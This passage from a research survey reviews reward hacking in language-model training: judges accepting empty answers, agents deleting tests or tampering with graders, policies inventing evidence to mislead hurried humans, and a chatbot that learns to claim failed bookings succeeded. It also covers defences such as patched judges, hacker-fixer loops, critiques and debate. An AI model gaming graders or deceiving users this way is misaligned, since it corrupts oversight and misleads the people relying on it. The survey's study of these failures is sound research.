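For questions with known answers, developers often have a language model compare the policy's answer with the correct one and reply yes or no. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run of this kind that collapsed. The policy stopped solving problems and produced only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge, a 72-billion-parameter model, accepted as correct. According to *Checking the Checkers*, 94% of the outputs became "Thought Process:". Other judges made similar mistakes. GPT-4o, for example, accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." as a correct answer to 54% of the problems in a school arithmetic set.

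Zhao and colleagues then trained a new judge to reject near-empty answers. They had another model write solutions to 20,000 questions from an existing dataset of 160,000 judged answers, kept only the first sentence of each solution, and labeled it incorrect. They trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on the original and new examples together, and tested it on ten near-empty answers that were not in the added data. It accepted them 0.1% of the time on average, and at most 2.9% for any one answer on any one dataset. Its agreement with human judgments stayed high.

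The patch accounts for only part of the improvement. Without it, a judge built from the same model and trained only on the original 160,000 examples accepted the ten answers 1.1% of the time on average, and 11.5% at worst. Still, the correction generalized, since examples made of full sentences also reduced errors on lone punctuation marks.

Resisting ten fixed answers is much easier than resisting a policy in training. Li, Wu and Liu (2025) later tried many other short strings on this judge in *AdvJudge-Zero*. On 2% to 10% of questions, depending on the dataset, at least one of these strings made the judge accept a wrong answer, while the original ten had almost no effect. They had found the strings by testing other models, so a search aimed at this judge might have found more. But none of the strings worked when they followed a complete but wrong solution.

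Li and colleagues also patched a different judge, with 30 billion parameters, and trained new policies against it. On a set of mathematics problems, five of ten runs against the unpatched judge collapsed into exploiting it, compared with none of ten against the patched one. Wrong answers that earned a reward fell from an average of 655 per run to 42, out of 8,000 outputs. Most of the exploits against the unpatched judge were empty answers. The patch targeted short strings, but across this and a second set of problems it also reduced accepted empty answers from 11,594 to 74.

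This is the clearest evidence here that patches can outpace exploits, but it comes from 500-step runs of a policy with only half a billion parameters. A more capable policy might find exploits that this one missed. However, greater ability doesn't always lead to more exploitation. When Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against the unpatched judge, it solved more problems legitimately and exploited the judge less.

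Two further results show limits to how far developers can rely on such patches. One judge resisted the strings from the start, accepting wrong answers on fewer than 4% of questions, yet all five training runs against it collapsed. This judge filled in and approved an answer when a solution broke off before reaching one, a flaw that testing on known exploits had not revealed.

The choice of examples also mattered more than their number. When Li and colleagues tested an unpatched judge with strings from unfamiliar models, it accepted wrong answers on 30% of questions. Training the judge on ten strings of varied kinds reduced the rate to 4%, but training it on 50 strings, mostly of two kinds, raised the rate to almost 100%. They trained the judge only once on each set, but the difference is large.

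### Repairing program graders round by round

When AI agents write software, a program usually grades the result by running tests. An agent may be able to exploit this kind of grader too, for example by deleting a failing test or tampering with the timer that measures speed. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), simple protections such as restricting access to files and protecting the grader reduced the rate of exploitation from 6.5% to 0.8%, while agents completed about as many tasks as before.

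*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for further weaknesses. One language model tries to pass the grader without doing the task, a second rewrites the grader to block the method, and a solver checks that honest solutions still pass. The loop used a weaker model, Gemini 3 Flash, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro then attacked the repaired graders. The stronger model's success rate fell from 76% to zero on KernelBench, which asks for fast code for graphics chips, and from 39% to 17% on Terminal Bench, a varied collection of command-line tasks. Exploits are more likely to run out when there is less to check. All the KernelBench tasks in the test use the same grader, so repairs made for one task protect the others, whereas Terminal Bench tasks need many different checks.

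Several of the same researchers later ran up to 15 rounds on 102 Terminal Bench tasks (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*). They had a weaker model repair the graders and tested them with Claude Opus 5. Before the first round, they moved each grader into a separate workspace that the agent could not modify.

| Stage of repair | Honest attempts that pass | Successful attacks without the grader's code | Successful attacks with the grader's code |
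|---|---|---|---|
| Original grader | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separate workspace | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| After round 2 | 92.8% | 18.3% | 76.8% |
| After round 5 | 91.8% | 13.1% | 72.9% |
| After round 10 | 91.5% | 12.7% | 67.0% |
| After round 15 | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

The success rate of attacks without access to the code hardly fell after the fifth round. For attacks with access, it was still falling at the end, but only by about 0.8 percentage points per round. Even if that pace continued, reaching zero would take roughly 80 more rounds.

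On one task, the repairs looked much like Yudkowsky's story. The agent had to fix an error in Astropy, a software library for astronomers. The first repair stopped the agent from submitting its own tests. The attacking model then disabled a comparison function that the grader used from another library. The repairing model wrote a new function, and the next attack overwrote it. Later attacks made up the answers to the test cases, skipped tests or ended the program early, and each led to another repair. But the series ended, at least for the available attackers. Opus 5 failed in all three attempts against the final grader, even with access to its code.

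Repeating the cycle worked better than making one large repair. When Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 successful attacks per task in advance and repaired each grader once, attacks with access to the code still succeeded 83% of the time. Dropping the checks on honest solutions lowered this to 73%, but the graders then rejected more legitimate work. The same tradeoff appeared over 15 rounds: removing those checks reduced the share of honest attempts that passed from 91% to 71%.

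Labeling is easier in this loop than in RLHF. The attacking model is told to cheat, so a passing grade is suspicious from the start, and another model only has to confirm how it cheated. An RLHF labeler reads a policy's ordinary outputs without that reason to suspect cheating.

On KernelBench, the repairs by Zeng and colleagues made exploits harder to find but did not remove them. Opus 5 never succeeded in exploiting the repaired grader without its code, but it succeeded in 81% of attempts with the code. A policy in training normally cannot read its grader, which is a reason for optimism. But Zeng and colleagues tested only three attempts per task, whereas reinforcement learning can make many thousands and reinforces any that succeed. They left training policies against the repaired graders to future work.

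## Experiments with weak or hurried labelers

To measure labeler error, researchers need a labeler who makes mistakes and a separate way to tell which outputs are good. They usually choose questions with known answers and hide the answers from the labeler, which is either a small model or a person given too little time. They then compare how often the labeler approves the policy's outputs with how often those outputs are correct.

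### People with a few minutes per answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter policies. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. The researchers trained the reading policy against a reward model built on human judgments. They had too few human judgments of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest test cases. People in a pilot study had checked programs in much the same way, with two or three simple tests each.

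People then judged outputs from before and after training. Thirty-five readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per answer, and ten programming students had ten minutes per program.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training | Change in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
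| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

The policies hardly became more accurate. The reading policy learned to invent convincing evidence and to argue consistently for a wrong answer, whereas the untrained policy had often contradicted itself. The programming policy wrote code that was harder to read, and its wrong programs could pass all the tests that the students wrote. The students worked at least as hard on the trained policy's programs, spending 558 seconds on each, compared with 540 for the untrained policy's. When Wen and colleagues trained policies on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the policies misled people far less often, so the imperfect rewards had caused the problem.

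Wen and colleagues set the rewards before training and did not update them. But their results suggest that a reward model retrained on the readers' judgments would have learned to favor many wrong answers, since the readers approved about two-thirds of them. The exploits were unrecognizable only under time pressure, because people without a time limit supplied the correct answers to the reading questions.

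### Fresh feedback from users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, did collect new labels as the policy changed. They imitated a company that trains a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In each round, the latest policy talked with simulated users, a language model rated the replies as those users would, and the policy trained on the ratings. The training method was a relative of DPO that learns from ratings of single replies, so the experiment had no reward model to retrain.

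The policy started as a safety-trained model with 8 billion parameters. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme with further training. In one scenario, the policy tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed, with an error the user could not see. The policy learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. In another, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted approval for it. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such encouragement, the policy learned to identify them from descriptions of their character and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity then looked no worse than before training.

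Williams and colleagues also had a second language model remove harmful conversations from each round's training data. In the booking scenario, this stopped the lies, but the policy instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning a trip to New York because of the weather. The second model often missed this subtler behavior.

The researchers designed these users to reward harmful replies, so the experiment does not show how common such users are. Paid labelers are also harder to target, because the policy usually has no information about the person who will rate its output, so it can exploit only weaknesses that labelers share.

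### Judges that score every output directly

Several experiments from 2026 leave out the reward model and have a weak language model score every output the policy produces during training. This eliminates reward-model error, so any exploit that spreads must be one the labeler overrates. Iterated retraining would approach the same situation if its reward model came to match all of the labeler's judgments.

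In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies at Scale AI to answer medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for a good answer. A grading model decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was those criteria's share of the total weight. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority of a panel of three leading models on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the majority on 92% of the criteria in both fields.

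Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured what share of the grader's newly credited criteria, by weight, all three panel members rejected. Under the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. They repeated the medical experiment under the weak grader with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion. The larger policies earned higher scores from the panel, but the share of rejected credits again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

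The difference also appeared on a separate medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong grader kept nearly all of its gain.

Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions throughout training, though the weak grader made about seven times as many. In 36% of the wrongly credited cases, the answer met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 35%, the grader credited something the answer had left unsaid, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. Retraining a reward model on the weak grader's judgments would therefore give it many examples of a few simple errors, which are the easiest kind to learn.

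The panel is not a perfect measure of truth. Its members scored between 79 and 81 on a scale where 100 means complete agreement with medical and science experts, while the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. GPT-4o-mini is weak only compared with the panel and is probably not weaker than a 7-billion-parameter policy. Each setting had a single training run.

A grader can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. When the panel used the medical rubrics, it preferred the policy trained with the strong grader to the original model on 86% of questions, but without the rubrics it preferred the original model on 78%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but much longer and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Human labelers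 who follow written instructions could make the same mistake, and retraining on their labels would not correct it.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to tell when to stop training without consulting the panel. They had the policy write answers after reading the rubric, then compared how probable those answers were for the policy with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the policy learns the criteria. Under the weak grader, they stopped converging or moved apart partway through training, and they were closest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The weak grader's own scores kept rising to the end of training, or nearly to the end. However, the method assumes that the rubric describes a good answer, so it cannot reveal flaws in the rubric.

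### A judge weaker than the policy

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used a judge that was clearly weaker than the policy. The task was competition-style mathematics with known answers. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 67% of the problems. The policy, a model in the class of the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, started slightly below that level but soon overtook the judge. The judge assessed each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of assessments that accepted it.

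The policy reached 72.6% accuracy, six percentage points above the judge's, so a policy can surpass the weak labeler that helps train it. But as training continued, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, and the judge became steadily worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Training on the true answers instead gave a peak accuracy of 77.3%. With an even weaker judge, the policy began exploiting the reward sooner.

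*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) compared 12 combinations of small policies and judges on school arithmetic problems. The judges saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer. The five combinations below all use Qwen2.5 models.

| Policy size | Judge size | Solutions the judge accepts, before and after | True accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 68%, 100% | 33%, 9% |
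| 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 57%, 91% | 33%, 25% |
| 0.5 billion | 7 billion | 47%, 58% | 33%, 33% |
| 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 78%, 99% | 61%, 43% |
| 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 66%, 78% | 61%, 61% |

Many of the accepted errors were ordinary. For example, the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a solution in which the policy worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Training on the true answers raised the larger policy's accuracy by about five points, so the method could work with a good reward. The smaller policy showed no clear gain from the true answers, but its accuracy did not collapse as it did under the weakest judges.

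Wang mainly asked whether exploitation depends on the judge's own skill or on its lead over the policy. This matters for iterated retraining because the policy improves while the labeler stays the same. If the lead mattered most, every successful round would make the next round's labels easier to exploit. But in the experiments, the 0.5-billion-parameter policy fooled a 3-billion-parameter judge about 3.5 times sooner than the 1.5-billion-parameter policy fooled a 7-billion-parameter judge, although the smaller judge had the larger lead over its policy. Across the 12 combinations, judges that were initially better at telling right from wrong solutions tended to end up less deeply fooled (rank correlation −0.69).

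Mahmoud and colleagues found similar results at three policy sizes, which also suggests that the judge's skill matters most. However, neither study tested a judge much less skilled than its policy. Wang included one judge smaller than its policy (0.6 billion parameters versus 1.5 billion), but it solved the problems almost as well as the policy did. Wang also cautions that 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations formally.

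### Several rounds with a weak labeler

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) comes closest to testing the loop itself. Small models supervised larger ones on school mathematics, database queries, and following instructions safely. In one of the mathematics experiments, the labeler had 2 billion parameters and the policy 7 billion.

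The small model first wrote example solutions, mistakes included, and the policy learned to imitate them. The policy was then more accurate than the examples, but less accurate than the same model trained on correct ones. In each round of preference training that followed, the policy wrote new answers, a version of the small model trained for comparisons chose one answer from each pair, and the policy trained with DPO on the small model's most confident choices.

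The table shows the policy's accuracy in that mathematics experiment, along with the results of an alternative that Ye and colleagues call iterative label refinement.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on fresh comparisons | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

With DPO, accuracy fell in every round after the first, even though the labels were always fresh. The decline was small, but several times the uncertainty of about 0.3 points that Ye and colleagues give for the first round. Across the tasks, DPO with weak labels improved little or not at all on imitation alone, and sometimes made the policy worse. DPO did improve the mathematics policy when a labeler that knew the correct answers made the comparisons, so the weak labels caused the poor results.

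With correct comparisons, a weaker KL penalty gave better results. With the small model's comparisons, a weak penalty reduced accuracy, and only a strong one allowed a modest gain. The invented example with three kinds of program followed the same pattern. Ye and colleagues conclude that weak labels require a penalty so strong that the policy cannot move far enough to unlearn the mistakes it picked up by imitation. They also tried three DPO variants with modified loss functions, including two designed for noisy labels. These ended between 33.9% and 35.3% after four rounds, probably because the labeler's errors were systematic.

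Iterative label refinement uses the labeler's comparisons to correct the example solutions instead. One round works as follows.

1. Split the examples into two halves and train a separate model on each half.
2. Have each model write new solutions to the problems in the half it has not seen.
3. Ask the labeler to compare each new solution with the existing one, and replace the existing one if the labeler prefers the new one. At most 15% of the examples change per round.
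4. Train a new policy from the base model by imitating the corrected examples.

The labeler's preferences decide which examples the policy imitates, but the policy earns no extra reward for solutions that impress the labeler more. If the labeler picks the better solution more than half the time, the examples improve on average. Replacing examples without the weak comparisons made the policy worse, so the comparisons were still necessary. Refinement also moved the policy further from its starting point in KL divergence than DPO did, so distance alone does not explain why DPO failed. Refinement might eventually fail too, given the slight drop in the fourth round.

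The results were milder with human labelers. Ye and colleagues hired online workers, who had one to two minutes to write each example answer and up to a minute for each comparison. Some answers were plainly wrong, such as one that described a random forest, a machine learning method, as an unmapped forest in nature. A labeler later replaced it with the model's correct explanation. Over two rounds with a 70-billion-parameter policy, DPO improved on imitation. It improved slowly with a strong KL penalty, and quickly with a weaker one before leveling off. Refinement did better than both. Ye and colleagues suggest that comparing everyday answers remains fairly easy in under a minute, so these labelers were still mostly reliable despite the time limits.

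None of these experiments retrained a reward model, and Ye and colleagues say that their findings still need testing with one.

Fresh labels can help even when the labeler is no better than the policy. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines a method in which the policy answers each question many times and its most common answer counts as correct. Votes from the current policy recovered most of the improvement that training on true answers would have brought. Outdated votes helped much less, although they were nearly as accurate. The method has no learned reward model, and it leaves less room for exploits, since only the final answer counts and a misleading argument earns no reward. The policy can still earn full reward by agreeing with itself on a wrong answer.

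### What reward models learn from weak labels

A reward model trained on weak labels might correct some of the labeler's mistakes, as a policy can when it imitates faulty examples. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, using reward models with 8 billion parameters and labeling models with 1 to 2 billion. They trained each reward model on the smaller model's labels for one preference dataset, then tested it on that dataset and on others. Three of the datasets concern helpfulness and three harmlessness.

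With the standard training method, the reward model was more accurate than its labeler on the original dataset in nine of 12 cases, but its accuracy often fell sharply on new data. One model trained on weak labels for HelpSteer3, a helpfulness dataset, agreed with the correct labels on 75.7% of that dataset's test pairs but only 54.4% of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs. The same model trained on correct labels scored 79.3% and 61.0% on the same two sets of pairs.

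Reward models trained on weak labels were on average 6.37 points less accurate on a new dataset than models trained on that dataset's correct labels. Training on correct labels for the original dataset would still have left a gap of 5.22 points, so the weak labels accounted for only 1.15 points. Le and colleagues reduced the loss from weak labels to 0.23 points by penalizing changes to the model's internal representations during training.

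Most of the loss thus came from a mismatch between the training data and the test data, the problem that iterated retraining is meant to solve. However, Le and colleagues did not train policies against these reward models or retrain them on new outputs. The 1.15-point figure is also an average over ordinary pairs of answers and may understate the effect on the outputs that policy training would favor.

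An experiment with the strategy game Freeciv shows how weak labels can make a reward model unreliable on a specific kind of case. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (2026) describes two judges trained on the same 3,592 pairs, one with labels based on replays of the games and the other with labels from a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The language model agreed with the replays on 68% of all pairs, but on only 49% of a difficult subset called traps. On new traps, the judge trained on replays was right 69% of the time, while the judge trained on the language model's labels was right 44% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Evidently, the second judge did not learn enough from the labeler's better judgments to handle the traps. Each judge was trained once, without further rounds.

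### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have retrained a reward model over several rounds on a weak labeler's judgments of the policy's new outputs while also checking the policy against an independent measure of truth.

| Study | Weak judgments of new outputs during training | Learned reward model | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | None | For reading only, trained once | True answers |
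| Williams and colleagues | Every round | None | Separate ratings of harmful behavior |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Every output | None | Panel of stronger models |
| Kenton and colleagues | Every output | None | True answers |
| Wang | Every output | None | True answers |
| Ye and colleagues | Every round | None | True answers, or a stronger model's ratings |
| Le and colleagues | No policy training | Trained once | Correct labels on other data |

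A direct test could use competition mathematics, or programs with hidden test cases, and a fixed labeler that the policy can outperform, as in the work of Kenton and colleagues. Researchers would run four versions of the test with the same policy, KL penalty and number of training steps.

- Trained once: the reward model learns from weak labels on the original policy's outputs.
- Retrained: the reward model learns from weak labels on each round's new outputs, added to all the earlier ones.
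- Retrained with correct labels: the procedure is the same, but the labels come from the true answers.
- No reward model: the weak labeler scores every output directly.

The first two versions should use the same total number of labels, so that any difference between them comes from how fresh the labels are. Comparing the second and third versions would show how much labeler error hurts the results. Comparing the second and fourth would show whether a reward model generalizes past its labeler's mistakes. If it does, the retrained version should stay more accurate than the version without a reward model. If retraining only produces a better copy of the labeler, the two versions should grow more alike with each round.

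At regular intervals, the researchers would collect the reward model's score, the labeler's judgment and the true result for the same outputs, to separate reward-model error from labeler error. Retraining should reduce reward-model error, but labeler error may grow over the rounds, as in the example with three kinds of program. The test should therefore run well beyond four rounds and cover several strengths of the KL penalty. It would also need thousands of test problems, because with 500, chance shifts measured accuracy by about two points, as much as the decline Ye and colleagues found with DPO.

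Small models could supply the labels cheaply, but human labelers would cost far more. If people spent ten minutes on each program, as in the study by Wen and colleagues, comparing 1,000 pairs of programs in each of four rounds would take about 1,300 hours, compared with 150 hours for the human evaluations in that study.

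## Attempts to give the loop better labels

A labeler who overrates an exploit in one round will overrate it again in the next, so correcting the error takes information the labeler is not already using. That information could come from a critic that points out the flaw, from answers already known to be correct, or from knowledge the models have but do not yet use when they score outputs.

### Critiques and debate

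A critique is a language model's list of possible flaws in an output, which the labeler reads before judging it. It helps most with flaws that are hard to find but easy to confirm. In the three-program example, a critique identifying the line that silently drops records would let the labeler check the claim quickly and recognize the exploit.

Early studies at OpenAI showed that model-written critiques help labelers find flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues found that labelers given critiques reported about 50% more flaws in summaries. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a critic that caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that labelers had rated flawless. The critic reported some bugs that did not exist,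 but people working with it raised fewer false alarms than it did alone and caught about as many real bugs.

False alarms cancel part of the critic's benefit. In the example, the labeler prefers a silent program to an honest one 73% of the time. Suppose the labeler follows the critic whenever it flags only one of the two programs. A critic without false alarms must flag about 32% of silent programs for honest ones to win most comparisons. If it also flags 20% of honest programs, it must flag about 45% of silent ones.

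*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reduces false alarms by checking the grader's critiques. The grader is a model that scores mathematical proofs and lists their flaws, trained at first on proofs that experts had graded. It can correctly give a bad proof a low grade but invent the flaws, so a second model checks whether they are real. By the second model's own ratings, the average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, and the grades stayed as accurate as before. As the policy improved and its errors became harder to find, the researchers had the grader examine each new proof many times and retrained it on the flaws that the second model confirmed. In the last two rounds, these automatic labels completely replaced human ones. With extra computation at test time, the final policy scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam mathematics competition.

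This is a strong result for assisted labeling, because the labels kept pace with a policy that was improving quickly. But proofs are a favorable case, because one wrong step can invalidate a proof and a reader can usually confirm the error once someone has found it. A misleading public policy recommendation may contain no clearly false sentence.

In debate, one model defends an answer, another attacks it, and the labeler acts as judge after reading both. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training reduced the reward hacking they had seen with their weak judge of mathematics. Debate depends on true arguments being easier to defend than false ones. If the judge has too little time to check quotations, a debater could learn to invent evidence, as the reading-comprehension policy of Wen and colleagues did.

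A critic's average detection rate can overstate how much it helps, because training shifts the policy toward whatever the critic misses. Suppose a critic catches only the silent programs in the example that are written in one common style, which make up half of them. The reward model learns to score that style at 0, but the other half still score 2. The final share of honest programs rises from 91.3% to 94.8% at β = 0.5, but only from 0.4% to 0.8% at β = 0.1. Developers therefore need to measure a critic on the outputs of the policy trained against it.

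### Known answers as labels

When a task has known answers, developers can use them to correct labels that people or models get wrong. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, built a retraining loop this way for school mathematics problems. The policy, called the prover, earned reward in a helpful role for correct solutions that a small verifier accepted, and in a sneaky role for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted. After each round, the researchers retrained the verifier on the prover's solutions, with the known answers as labels, and then trained the prover again.

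Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. Time-limited human judges got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions but worse at checking the sneaky prover's. So the sneaky prover had found exploits that the judges did not recognize, and the verifier could learn to reject them only because its labels came from the answers. If the judges had labeled the solutions, retraining would have taught the verifier to accept many of these exploits.

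A second approach uses known answers to select which of its own judgments the reward model learns from. In *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained policies to answer questions about very long documents. The policy first quoted the passages it would rely on and then answered. A reward model scored the quotations from 1 to 5, and the policy's reward weighted this score at 0.3, a correct answer at 0.6 and the right format at 0.1. Every 20 steps, the researchers retrained the reward model on recent outputs for which its score agreed with whether the answer was correct.

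| Reward model's score for the quotations | Answer correct | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High | Kept as an example of good evidence | Discarded |
| Low | Discarded | Kept as an example of bad evidence |

Retraining raised the reward model's accuracy at picking the best of six sets of quotations from 69% to 74% over 60 steps. A policy trained with a fixed reward model stopped improving after about step 50, while one trained with the full method kept improving. The full method's largest gain over training on correct answers alone was for a model that already reasoned well, which averaged 63.1% across eight benchmarks, compared with 59.2%.

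But the filter discards cases in which the reward model and the answer disagree, including the reward model's clearest mistakes. If the reward model gives irrelevant quotations a high score and the answer is wrong, the filter removes the example, so it can't be used as a correction. The data still includes correct guesses made despite irrelevant quotations, and treats those quotations as good evidence. Such lucky guesses seem to have been rare. Human annotators examined 100 questions that two trained policies had both answered correctly, and judged the quotations sufficient in 97.3% of cases for the full method and 92.6% for the policy rewarded only for answers. There is also a sensible reason for the filter, since a wrong answer can follow from good quotations and bad reasoning.

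The 2025 technical report on Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes an attempt to extend such corrections to tasks without known answers. The model acts as its own critic, judging its answers to open-ended requests against written criteria. Developers keep updating the critic with the policy's recent outputs on tasks that a program can check, hoping this will also improve its judgments on open-ended tasks.

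It is not yet known whether this transfer works for unrecognizable exploits. A critic that has learned to find arithmetic errors might get better at checking all arguments, or only at checking arithmetic. Le and colleagues found that even reward models trained on correct labels lost accuracy on unfamiliar data, which is a reason to doubt that the transfer works. Cotra argues that the policy can also learn to be careful only on tasks where its mistakes are discovered. A fair test would update the critic on one kind of checkable task and measure both critic and policy on a very different kind, whose answers the researchers keep out of training. A drop in exploits on the second kind of task would be evidence of transfer. The gains on document questions and school mathematics are not such evidence, because the answers were available throughout.

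### Reward models that label for themselves

Other methods update the reward model on the policy's new outputs without new judgments from outside. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes SAVE, which gives the reward model a second output that predicts the average score of the current policy's answers to each prompt.

1. Draw 16 answers to a prompt and score them.
2. Mark answers that score above the predicted average as good and those below it as bad. Leave out answers close to the average.
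3. Retrain the reward model to push the good answers further above the average and the bad ones further below it.
4. Update the predicted average, then train the policy on the new scores.

SAVE raised the average accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter reward model on six public benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%. More training on existing preference pairs raised it only to 76.4%, and SAVE with a frozen policy raised it to 76.5%. The benchmarks come with their own correct labels, so the improvement is real, though small. Policies trained from scratch against the improved reward model also did better on two chatbot benchmarks. One explanation is that the reward model had already learned enough to judge many of these cases but did so inconsistently, and that training on its clearest judgments made it more consistent.

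The same procedure strengthens a reward model's confident mistakes. In the three-program example at β = 0.5, the settled policy's average score is 1.06, so SAVE would count silent programs, which score 2, as good and honest programs, which score 1, as slightly bad. With the settings used in the experiments, the method at first leaves out answers within about 1.1 points of the average, which would exclude both kinds. This margin shrinks to zero by the middle of training, after which the updates would raise the scores of silent programs and lower those of honest ones.

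According to a theorem in the same paper, policy training naturally produces the examples the reward model can learn most from. The proof assumes that the loss in step 3 rises whenever the reward model's true errors grow. That assumption fails for an exploit that the reward model confidently overrates, because the loss depends only on the model's own scores and is low when those scores are far apart.

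Cruder ways of choosing labels can introduce mistakes. One alternative that Wang and colleagues tested labels the highest-scoring answer in each group as better than the lowest-scoring one. For a passage about early color film, the policy gave the topic as "Color cinematography" in one answer and "Color motion-picture photography" in another. Both are correct, but they scored 7.47 and 7.72, so this method would train the reward model to prefer the second wording. SAVE labels both as good because both scores are above the predicted average of 5.38.

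*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) also trains the reward model on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, but gives it an extra input, the policy's internal activations while it processes each answer. These activations could in principle contain information that the text does not, such as the policy's uncertainty about a claim. Huang and colleagues found that answers with the same human preference label produced more similar activations than answers with different labels. In their experiments, the method raised win rates on a chatbot benchmark by 5 to 8 percentage points. But the training signal still comes from the reward model's own ranking, which gives it no information about whether honest or silent programs are better, even if their activations differ.

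### What the theory of self-rewarding training guarantees

In self-rewarding training, one model both writes the answers and scores them. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simple version of this converges. In that version, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it, and each round uses the current model as the reference for a KL penalty with weight β. The best policy for each round is then found by raising every probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescaling them to sum to one.

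Suppose a model gives 60% probability to one answer and 40% to another, and β is 1. Each round squares the probabilities and rescales them, so the first answer rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds, whether it is right or wrong.

The main theorem limits how often the final model remains unsure. It covers prompts on which the model gives its own most likely answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the share of such prompts is at most

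(1/(γδ√n)) · (1/√c + √κ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2))

where n is the number of samples per round and T the number of rounds. The starting model enters only through κ, the average of 1 divided by the probability of its most likely answer, so κ is large when the model is unsure. The other two constants describe the whole run: c is the lowest probability that any most likely answer ever has, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a most likely answer and the runner-up. The term with κ shrinks exponentially as T grows, so a model that starts out unsure can still become confident after a few rounds.

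The bound does not depend on the true answer. Fu and colleagues describe the early rounds as building internal consistency rather than fitting an outside preference. Greater consistency can improve accuracy when the model's most likely answer is usually right, because the model then gives that answer more reliably. On questions where the most likely answer is wrong, the same guarantee implies that the model will become confidently wrong. The theorem also concerns this particular reward, while many practical self-rewarding systems ask the model to grade its answers in words.

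### Scoring criteria that change with the policy

Several methods from 2026 have a model rewrite the scoring criteria as the policy improves. A fixed rubric stops being useful once every answer meets all its criteria, because the policy can't learn from equal scores. New criteria can make the scores differ again, but they must also give better answers higher scores.

In *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), one model reads a group of the policy's answers and writes criteria for them, and another model decides which answers meet each criterion. The writer's reward is the weighted average of v · (1 − v) over the criteria, where v is the share of answers that meet a criterion. This value is zero when all or none of the answers meet the criterion and highest when half do. It doesn't depend on whether the criterion favors better answers, so "cites a source" and "does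 not cite a source" earn the same amount.

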